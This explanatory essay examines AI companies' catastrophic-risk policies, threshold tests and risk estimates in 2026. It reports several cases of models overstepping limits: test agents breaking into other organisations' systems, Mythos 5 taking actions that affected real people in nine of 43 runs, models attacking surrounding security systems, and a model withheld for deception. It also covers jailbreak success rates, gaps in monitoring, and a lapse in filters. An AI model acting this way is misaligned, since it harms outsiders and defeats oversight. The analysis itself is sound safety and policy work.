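Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current version, took effect in July and sets four thresholds for catastrophic risks. A model crosses the first if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the second if it could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of that kind. The third applies to a model that people rely on so heavily, and give so much access, that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.

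The fourth threshold concerns models that automate research, especially AI research. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress, so that two years of progress happen in one. In Anthropic's example, better algorithms and more computing power together multiply the effective scale of AI training by 9 in an ordinary year. At double the pace, they would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81.

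The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. For each threat, its experts first assess the risk that remains after safeguards and discuss whether the models have crossed the relevant threshold. They then assess the overall risk. Next, in the risk-benefit determination, the company explains whether it believes the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors.

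A surgeon goes through similar steps, but Anthropic's risk-benefit determination is much less definite than a break-even hazard. Anthropic does not specify a unit for benefits or how large they must be to justify a given risk, so two executives could follow the policy with the same evidence and reach opposite decisions.

Suppose that withdrawing a model for a year would cause 50 deaths, because hospitals and emergency services use it, and that the catastrophe it might cause would kill 100,000 people. The break-even hazard would be 50/100,000, or 0.05 percent a year. A "low" risk could mean 1 percent a year, in which case the company should withdraw the model, or 0.01 percent, in which case it should leave the model in use.

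### When other companies' models are part of the argument

Marginal risk is the harm one model adds beyond what other available models and tools already make possible. Anthropic may decide that AI poses a high risk across the industry but go ahead partly because its own models add little to it. In that case, it must also publish four analyses: how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors, how that comparison affected its assessment, the benefits of continuing (including its ability to contribute to safety research), and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

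If marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report. A smaller role requires the extra analyses but not the approvals, and the policy does not define "major".

Restricting one AI model may achieve little if a malicious user can switch to another, just as competing risks in surgery mean that a man with severe heart failure may gain little from an aneurysm repair. But the man's heart failure does not depend on his surgeon's reasoning, whereas the availability of other models depends partly on whether their developers reason the same way. If five companies offer equally dangerous models, each can correctly argue that withdrawing its own would change little, and all five models stay on the market.

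A company can also mislead itself by measuring risks and benefits against different baselines. Suppose a model causes 10 units of harm and 20 units of benefit a year, but without it, its users would cause 9 units of harm and get 18 units of benefit with a competitor's model. The net benefit is 10 units if the company counts all the harm and benefit, or 1 unit if it counts only what its model adds. If it counts only the added harm but all of the benefit, it gets 19 units, which is wrong on either baseline. Anthropic's policy calls for a benefits analysis but does not specify a baseline.

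OpenAI uses marginal risk more narrowly. It may lower its required safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a similarly dangerous system without comparable protections. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The last condition prevents OpenAI from matching its least careful competitor, but its safeguards could still end up only slightly stronger.

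### The commitment to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a stricter policy, which it described as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risk "below acceptable levels". In practice, the company used capability levels rather than a risk threshold, and listed the safeguards that each level required. If it could not put those safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, it would pause.

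The commitment always had an exception, and Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* how it widened. The first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless and malicious developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections.

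Anthropic dropped the commitment mainly because one company cannot control the total risk from AI. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections determine how fast AI advances, and the careful developer can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic (2026) also gave other reasons when it announced the change. Its tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade governments and competitors to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. Some safeguards that its old policy called for at higher levels might be impossible for any company to build alone. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, had concluded that protecting a model's weights from the most capable state hackers was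 "currently not possible".

Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, also note that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could force it to adopt very expensive safeguards or pause. Similarly, a surgeon who lost money on every aneurysm above 5.5 cm might be tempted to record a smaller diameter.

The new policy still commits Anthropic to delays in two situations, both involving models that cross the threshold for automated research. If the company has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If all competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will delay until it matches them. Neither commitment applies in a close race with a careless competitor, the situation that worries Anthropic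 most. In that situation, the company says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

Williams and Freund's main objection is that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators, while a report that admits a high risk and defends the release anyway will draw less. A pause would also have shown other companies and governments that Anthropic took the danger seriously. Anthropic has also lost trust over the change, because many people had thought the commitment was binding and the company had not corrected them.

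Williams and Freund also worry that competitors will weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to remove from its published reports. It must obtain an outside review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if a report leaves out important information and covers models that have crossed the threshold for automated research. Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic thinks only collective action will work, it should campaign harder for regulation.

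Even so, they conclude that openly dropping the commitment was better than keeping one Anthropic would not follow. They had doubted that the company would ever pause, and they value the new Risk Reports, which also cover some models the company uses only internally.

That conclusion depends on how much a company would lose by pausing. Short pauses seem possible without an agreement between companies. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company halted part of the training of its latest models for two weeks while it improved its security. Stopping alone for a year would be much harder. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but wants laws that would slow the whole industry.

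### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the law

OpenAI sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches High when it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical when it creates a new kind of danger. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it must also have them during development. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

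A model that crosses a threshold can still be released. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. The company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, which it now considered sufficient. It released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Crossing the threshold led to extra work and a second decision, much as a 5.5 cm aneurysm leads to a conversation with a surgeon but not always to an operation.

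Anthropic says its first policy, from 2023, encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones. Google DeepMind also defines its thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels, by what a model could do.

Legal rules have added a test of whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company follows the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53). The California law requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks but lets them choose their own thresholds. Under this framework, OpenAI counts a harm as severe if a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A disaster could easily meet that threshold and still be too small to count under the company's own safety policy.

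To meet the European rules, OpenAI sorts models by ability into tiers for each kind of risk. The top two tiers for cyberattacks closely follow the High and Critical levels. OpenAI then decides whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable. If it is not, the company must add safeguards or hold the model back. The decision includes a safety margin for error in the tests. For example, OpenAI has treated some models as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence that they had, because it could not rule this out. But it has not published a probability at which a risk becomes unacceptable.

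Under the Code, a developer can also compare its model with other models. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, has written a template for companies that want to follow the Code, which includes a section on "similarly safe or safer models". A comparison with a safe model is more reassuring than a marginal-risk argument, which may compare a model with a dangerous one.

| Policy | What the thresholds measure | What the company must decide before going ahead | Do benefits count? |
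|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Capability, how people use the model, and the pace of AI progress | Whether the benefits justify the remaining risk | Yes, in a separate step |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Capability in three areas | Whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Not among the listed grounds for judging safeguards |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Capability, in tiers | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable, with a safety margin | Not in the test for accepting risk |

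Of these three policies, only Anthropic's has a separate step for weighing benefits. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the executives who review its safeguards, considers the model's capability, the harm it could lead to, the strength of the safeguards and the risk from other companies' models. The group accounts for the drawbacks of safeguards indirectly, by trying to recommend measures that are as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

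Surgeons chose 5.5 cm by comparing the danger of an aneurysm with the danger of an operation, so safer surgery would be a reason to lower the threshold. OpenAI's thresholds leave out the benefits of a model. They mark the point where severe harm becomes a meaningful possibility, and they would stay the same if withdrawing a model became ten times as costly. A reasonable defence of this approach is that a company that earns money from a model will be tempted to exaggerate its benefits, and ignoring them leaves the company one less way to justify a release.

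### How much can a capability test show?

An ultrasound scan measures the diameter of an aneurysm directly, but AI companies usually have to infer whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI first runs automated tests of abilities that roughly indicate whether the model has crossed it. If the result is unclear, the company can order slower and more expensive studies, such as laboratory experiments or attempts by experts to misuse the model.

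According to OpenAI, a low score on some of these tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score does not prove that it has. Even a low score is not conclusive, because users may later find better ways to draw out the model's abilities. The company therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do.

Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low. Passing them does not show that the risk is high either. The company supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. By contrast, twelve-year results from a trial of aneurysm surgery are still useful, because human arteries have hardly changed since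 the trial began.

The threshold for automated research has been particularly hard to define. Anthropic revised it in April 2026 and again in July. In the July revision, it decided that the threshold would not be met if AI greatly sped up research but other sources of progress slowed down enough to keep the overall pace the same.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in November that it had met this threshold. The company based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts expected progress as well as observed progress. Similarly, a surgeon could schedule an operation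 for a fast-growing 5.3 cm aneurysm without recording it as 5.5 cm.

A model can also cross a threshold without posing a high risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

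### From capability to harm

Researchers linked diameter to rupture by following patients and counting ruptures. A comparable AI study would follow models with different capability scores and count the serious harms per year of use. Anthropic's policy cites no study of this kind. Anthropic and OpenAI connect capability to harm through threat models, which describe how an AI model could contribute to a disaster. A threat model can show that a disaster is possible, but not how often to expect one.

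Even with many incidents to count, the study would face the same problem as the aneurysm registries, where repairs lower the rupture rate. AI companies put their strongest safeguards on their most capable models. If those models caused little harm, researchers could not easily tell whether the capability was less dangerous than feared or the safeguards had worked.

A simple formula shows where capability enters. Suppose N people would like to use a model for a serious attack each year. Let a be the share who can get access to it, s the share of those who get past its safeguards, and u the amount by which the model's help raises each one's chance of success. The expected number of extra successful attacks is

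N × a × s × u.

Capability mainly affects u. Suppose, with invented values, that there are 1,000 people, 50 percent have access to the model, 10 percent of those get past the safeguards, and the model raises their chance of success by 2 percentage points. The model then causes one extra attack a year. A model that is twice as helpful to attackers but available to only 5 percent of them would cause 0.2 extra attacks a year, a fifth as many, despite being more capable.

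A more capable model can also have stronger safeguards. OpenAI found Astra much better at attacking software than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but also much harder to trick into helping with an attack. In tests with prompts designed to get around safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and Sol refused 59 percent, so the share that got past Astra's refusals was about a fifth of Sol's.

Attackers can try more than once, however. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of getting past Astra's refusals, ten attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of

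1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59, or 59 percent.

For Sol, the figure would be over 99 percent. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI's other systems, which look for misuse across conversations, could stop someone before the tenth try. But the calculation shows why a high refusal rate in a test may give less protection than it seems to.

Unlike an aneurysm's danger, a model's danger depends partly on people's intentions, and the number of people who would misuse it depends on who can use it. OpenAI initially gave a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities, with plans to add more people who defend computer systems. Attackers and defenders use the same skill to find flaws, so a model with the same score could lead to more attacks in one group of users and fewer in another.

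Harm can also occur without a malicious user. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI later built a simulation to see whether its models would attack the surrounding security systems when a task was too hard. Sol, with its usual safeguards off, tried to in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra, a more capable model, never did.

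## Can a rate of serious harm be estimated for an AI model?

Researchers could estimate how often an AI model causes common kinds of harm if companies published the right records. For catastrophes, they can only estimate the rate through a chain of judgments. In one chain that Anthropic has published, the high estimate is 400 times the low one.

Researchers in the English aneurysm screening programme could measure a rupture rate because they had a defined event (a rupture), a count, a measure of exposure (person-years) and a fairly stable population (the men's arteries behaved much the same throughout the study). AI researchers trying to estimate a rate of serious harm have trouble with all four.

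### What counts as a catastrophe?

Doctors broadly agree on what a rupture is, but AI companies and lawmakers define catastrophic harm in very different ways. OpenAI's framework for regulators sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risks, has drafted a law that would make developers liable for 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, significant disruption of critical infrastructure or $1 billion in property damage. The draft counts harm from a single event or in total over any 12 months, so 100 separate deaths in a year would qualify.

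Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for much larger dangers, such as threats to human survival or global stability. A company using that definition could correctly call catastrophic risk low while expecting an attack every few years that kills 100 people.

Public lists of AI incidents use looser definitions. In August 2026, the OECD's incident monitor added an entry for Anthropic's latest Risk Report. The entry, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), explains that no harm had occurred but that the model could plausibly lead to some. Counting such entries as harms would raise the estimated rate whenever a company became more open about its risks.

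### Counting incidents and chances

Even a clearly defined incident can be hard to find. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three cases in which a model had gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems. A fourth case was in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious.

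Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is a rate of one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The rates differ almost entirely because they are divided by different sets of transcripts. Many of the 481 million probably had no connection to the internet, so including them is like including men without an aneurysm when calculating a rupture rate.

Neither figure describes ordinary use, because the models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards and Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access. All four incidents also happened in tests that the same outside partner had built and misconfigured. They are more like several ruptures in one patient than ruptures in four unrelated people, so they are weaker evidence of how often to expect another.

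Outsiders often have no count of incidents. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, asked Anthropic how many times in the past year a model it used internally had acted outside its authorised container, the closed-off space it runs in. In a follow-up letter, Casar (2026) complained that the company had not answered. Anthropic may not know the full number, because its automated monitors examine only a sample of some internal traffic. For one category the sample is 0.2 percent, so an event that left traces in only one transcript would have a one in 500 chance of being sampled.

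The models being assessed also change quickly. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report focused on Claude Opus 4.6. Six months later, Anthropic was assessing Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that it calls Model 2. By the time anyone had counted enough incidents to estimate Opus 4.6's rate of serious harm precisely, most of its users might have moved to another model.

### From small harms to catastrophes

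Some harms are common enough to count. In its threat intelligence report for September, Anthropic (2026) describes misuse of its models by criminals, politically motivated people and groups with suspected links to governments. A company could publish the number of confirmed cases per million users each month, much as hospitals publish infection rates. The rate would exclude undetected cases, but the company could use it to judge whether a new safeguard had helped.

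For catastrophes the count is zero. As with the iliac aneurysms, a short record without an event rules out only fairly high rates.

One way to estimate the rate of serious harm is to extrapolate from smaller harms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI contributes to 100 incidents a year that each cost at least $1 million. If incidents become ten times rarer with every tenfold increase in cost, one costing at least $1 billion should happen about once in ten years. If they become 30 times rarer at each step, it should happen about once in 270 years. A few years of records could easily fit both patterns. The largest disasters may also have different causes, in which case we could learn very little about the risk of an engineered pandemic from a thousand cases of fraud.

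Searching a model directly for rare behaviour has similar limits. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explains that current methods look for inputs that make the model behave catastrophically, but there may be too many possible inputs to search thoroughly. Such inputs may therefore exist even if the search finds none.

### Asking experts

Researchers can also ask specialists for their own estimates, a method called expert elicitation. In a Delphi study, experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and can then revise their own. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) ran an online Delphi study with 24 American experts in AI and policy to learn which laws and policies would do most to make an AI catastrophe less likely. Experts might answer that fairly well without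 knowing how likely a catastrophe is, as a surgeon can know that quitting smoking lowers a patient's risk of rupture without knowing exactly what that risk is.

In Lederle's survey, vascular surgeons' guesses about rupture were generally too high, which is a reason to be cautious about asking experts for the probability itself. Those surgeons had treated many ruptures, and researchers could eventually check their guesses. Nobody has experience of an AI catastrophe, and nobody can yet check which experts are good at predicting one.

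Sometimes the panel is very small. In its August report, Anthropic looked at whether AI was speeding up research in other fields, and its 10 percent figure for robotics came from one interview.

### Uplift trials

In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to attempt a task with or without an AI model, then compare how many succeed or how long they take. This gives an estimate of *u* in the earlier formula for extra attacks, N × a × s × u, but not of N, the number of people who want to carry out an attack.

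Anthropic cites a study of 2025 models that found an uplift of 1.42 times. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on the August report, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is not very worried by an effect of that size, since AI speeds up almost all mental work. Mowshowitz worries more about a tenfold effect, or about AI that lets people do things they could not otherwise have done. A ratio cannot describe the second case, because the success rate without AI is zero.

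A trial of the dangerous task itself would also have to be very large. If 1 percent of untrained people could complete it without AI and 1.42 percent with it, researchers would need about 10,600 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. So they have to test easier tasks or single steps, and then judge what the results mean for a whole attack.

Anthropic also tries to measure uplift in real cases of misuse by asking how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of an attack. This avoids artificial tasks, but there is no comparison group, so investigators have to guess what the same criminals would have done without the model.

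### Multiplying probabilities

A risk model breaks a disaster into steps, gives each step a probability and multiplies the probabilities. Anthropic's August report contains a short risk model for new biological weapons far more damaging than COVID-19, covering groups that already have substantial resources. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic gives each group a 1 to 10 percent chance of trying to develop such a weapon and each attempt a 1 to 10 percent chance of success. It puts the chance that someone uses or accidentally releases an existing weapon at 5 to 20 percent per decade.

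With the highest values, the risk from one group is

0.10 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.002, or 1 in 500 per decade.

With the lowest, it is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.000005, or 1 in 200,000.

The overall figures in the report run from 1 in 50 to 1 in 20,000 per decade. Both are exactly ten times the figure for one group, so Anthropic seems to have assumed about ten groups. The 400-fold difference comes from multiplying the three ranges (10 × 10 × 4), none of which looks very wide by itself.

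The extremes are unlikely, since every step would have to be at the same end of its range. The average risk is about 1 in 600 per decade if the steps are independent and each probability is equally likely to lie anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, where going from 1 to 2 percent counts as much as going from 5 to 10. This estimate is more useful than either extreme, but it depends on the ranges being right.

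Mowshowitz thinks the estimates are too low, because countries have often tried to build terrible weapons and accidental releases have happened before. He also suggests that the chance of success should depend on how much AI helps.

That question matters most when a company decides whether to restrict a model. The figures cover the whole danger from such weapons, but the company needs to know how much of that danger would disappear without the model. If the model raised every attempt's chance of success by a third (an invented figure), it would add about 1 in 1,800 per decade to the average risk of 1 in 600. If the attackers could use another company's model instead, the model might add almost nothing.

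The choice of estimate also changes the expected cost. Anthropic notes that a 1 percent yearly chance of another COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. If that figure is $200 billion, and the new weapon would do ten times as much damage as the pandemic, then the highest estimate, 0.2 percent a year, gives an expected loss of $400 billion a year, and the lowest gives $1 billion. A very costly restriction might be worthwhile if the highest estimate is right but wasteful if the lowest is.

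### A formula without numbers

Anthropic says on its policy page that its Risk Reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but it rates most threats in words.

| Threat | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment (called sabotage in February) | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | Very low | Low |
| Existing types of chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible, later corrected to low | Low |
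| New types of chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

The August assessment of misalignment comes closest to a calculation. Anthropic defines the risk as the expected catastrophic harm that its safeguards would fail to prevent. It divides this among misalignment it already knows about, unknown severe misalignment that shows up in many situations, and unknown severe misalignment that shows up only in particular ones. For each kind,

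expected harm = P × H × U,

where P is the probability that the misalignment occurs, H is the harm to expect if it does, and U is the share of that harm that gets past the safeguards. The total is the sum of the three results. Anthropic then fills in the formula like this:

| Kind of misalignment | Probability or expected harm | Will Anthropic prevent the catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
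| Unknown, in many situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, in particular situations | Expected harm is low | Likely |

These words are too imprecise to multiply. One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 5 percent and another 0.1 percent. If "somewhat likely" to prevent the harm leaves between 20 and 50 percent of it, the product of P and U for the middle row could be anything from 0.02 to 2.5 percent. That 125-fold range doesn't include any uncertainty in H.

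The factors also depend on each other. Much of the argument depends on Anthropic's claim that its models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", the ability to act against the company without leaving evidence. If that claim is wrong, Anthropic's failure to find severe misalignment and the safeguards that rely on detecting it are both much less reassuring.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 5 percent chance that the models can hide what they do. If they can't, P is 1 percent and U is 30 percent. If they can, P is 20 percent and U is 90 percent. The average of P × U is then about 1.2 percent. Averaging P and U separately and then multiplying the averages would give only 0.64 percent. This mistake roughly halves the estimate because it ignores that P and U are both higher if the models can hide what they do.

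### How one test changed the rating

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the danger from misaligned models very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic kept that rating in February 2026 and raised it to "low" in August, mainly because of what its models had done in hacking tests.

The most serious case came from the UK's AI Security Institute in late July. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards Anthropic uses on its public models were off. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the security parts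 of the report, adds that the institute ran the same challenge 122 times with several models. Only one run without Mythos 5 led to such actions.

Nine out of 43 is 21 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 11 to 35 percent. This is a proper rate because it has a defined event, a count and a known number of chances. But it applies only to one challenge, with internet access and without safeguards, so it would make no sense to multiply it by the number of conversations Anthropic's customers have.

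The test can still change an estimate of the risk in ordinary use, because it gives evidence about the model's tendencies. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Anthropic had thought there was a 10 percent chance that Mythos 5 tends to harm outsiders to finish a narrow task. Suppose too that the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 0.5 percent if it has this tendency and 0.01 percent if it doesn't. Before the test, the estimated yearly risk is about 0.06 percent. If the test raises the chance of the tendency to 95 percent, the estimate rises to about 0.48 percent, eight times as high, even though no catastrophe has happened.

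How much the estimate should change depends on what the company already knew. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and the earlier ones to poor operational security and to two problems with its models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both problems in earlier publications. If it had already allowed for them in February, the test should have changed its estimate less, unless the behaviour was worse or more common than it had thought.

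Anthropic did not do a calculation of this kind. When it published the August report, it hadn't yet reviewed the institute's transcripts and thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it chose "low" because it had become less certain. Even apart from caution, being less certain can be a sound reason to raise an estimate. If a company is 90 percent sure that a risk is 0.01 percent but thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it is 1 percent, its average estimate is about 0.11 percent, eleven times the figure it considers most likely.

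Mowshowitz points out a simpler reason for the change. Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately created misalignment as "low" and includes it in the total. The total cannot be lower than one of its parts, so it could not be rated "very low". Mowshowitz would have chosen "medium", but Anthropic does not strictly define any of these words, so it is hard to say who is right.

Senior people at Anthropic disagreed about the decision, according to Mythos 5, which reviewed the assessment at the company's request. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the review, which took 24 minutes and drew on internal messages and code. Mythos 5 found the assessment largely faithful but called one part "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic said the criticisms were fair and published the assessment anyway.

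### When the tests stop working

Anthropic is also less sure of its rating for automated research. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". The models now do so well on these tests that a better model cannot score noticeably higher, just as an ultrasound machine that could not measure above 5 cm would not show an aneurysm growing past that size.

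Anthropic has built a harder test from problems its own researchers had solved, leaving out those that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, could diagnose reliably. Model 2 found the cause of 62.8 percent of the remaining problems, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85 percent. Scores on this test can still rise, but the 85 percent figure is a judgment. Anthropic admits that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood" of a disaster from automated research.

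METR has reviewed this part of both reports. In February, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 and weaker models automating research was very low, because the models were far from being able to do all the work. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR (2026) published both an original and an updated version of the review because Anthropic was planning to change the report.

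A badly supported conclusion can still be true. METR had far more of Anthropic's private data when it reviewed the August report than it had before, and that time it agreed that the risk was low.

The outside reviewers of the August misalignment assessment had less to work with. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they relied solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to block or redact their review but removed nothing. Reviewers who see only the report can find bad arguments in it, but not incidents that the company left out or never noticed.

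### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic missed a large gap in its safeguards for almost a year. It uses automatic filters to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they exchanged about 133 million messages and replies with the models. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught.

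The February report did not consider these platforms. After finding the gap, Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, check everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams were responsible for 757, and 378 came from exercises in which people tried to provoke dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

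If the check would have caught any serious attempt, the rule of three puts the share of contractors who made one below 3/50,000, or 0.006 percent. But 0.006 percent of 100 million users would be 6,000 people. If only one person in a million would ever ask a model for help with such a weapon, there would be a 95 percent chance that none of the 50,000 contractors would ask, and that the company would therefore find nothing even if the missing filters were essential.

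Contractors may also differ from ordinary users. Outside firms had vetted them, but often not well enough to stop someone dangerous, and Anthropic thinks a malicious person could probably have got one of these jobs. It thinks the gap is very unlikely to have led to real harm, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it also sees "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", and raised its rating for February to "low".

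The same problem arose with the two patients with iliac aneurysms who missed years of scans. A low estimate of harm is reliable only if someone has looked for the harm, and Anthropic found out only later that nobody had.

### The risk-benefit conclusion

In its February report, Anthropic wrote that its AI development and deployment so far "pass a societal cost-benefit test", because they keep the company in a position to do useful things. It came to the same conclusion in its August report, after raising some of its risk ratings. It gives no figure for the benefits in either report.

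The August list of benefits includes the limited release of Mythos Preview, support for AI safety laws, research on how models behave, and publication of information about risks. Mowshowitz sees some merit in these but points out that Anthropic cannot be objective about whether it should exist. The Long-Term Benefit Trust had not ordered an outside review of the August report.

Most of these benefits come from Anthropic being among the leading AI companies, and they would largely remain if it withdrew a single model. To decide whether to withdraw a model, the company would need to know what that model's users would lose without it.

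## What has restricting AI models cost, and what has it prevented?

Surgeons know how dangerous aneurysm repair is because hospitals count the patients who die after it. Nobody has made a similar count for the limits that companies and governments placed on AI models in 2026. The best figures describe a benefit, the number of software flaws that defenders fixed with a model unavailable to the public, but they do not show how many attacks those fixes prevented.

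When a company restricts an AI model, users can lose the work it would have done for them, and security teams can lose a tool for finding flaws before attackers do. Some users may switch to models with weaker safeguards. The company can also lose revenue and evidence about how people would have used the model.

The table lists the main cases of 2026. No company or official seems to have published a probability of harm to justify any of them.

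| Model | Who decided, and when | Danger cited | Who kept access | How long the limit lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic, April 7 | Finds and exploits software flaws | About 50 partners | Nine weeks, until a version with more safeguards came out |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US government, June 12 | A way around Fable 5's safeguards | Nobody at first, then over 100 US organisations (Mythos 5 only) | 19 days for Fable 5 |
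| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request, June 26 | Unforeseen cybersecurity risks | About 20 approved customers | At most 16 days |
| Model 2 | Anthropic, August | None | Anthropic's staff | No release planned |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, September 3 | Finds and exploits software flaws | The public, without the most dangerous abilities | No end date given |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI, September 28 | Deception, and acting without permission | Nobody outside OpenAI | Release cancelled |
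| Gemini 4 Argon | Google, September 30 | Not yet robust enough | A small group of testers | 13 days |

### A head start for defenders

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Other developers would soon have similar models, and some might be less careful. Anthropic therefore gave the model to organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix the flaws first. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, the software developer Willison (2026) thought the restriction sounded necessary.

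By May 22, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. At one bank, the model helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

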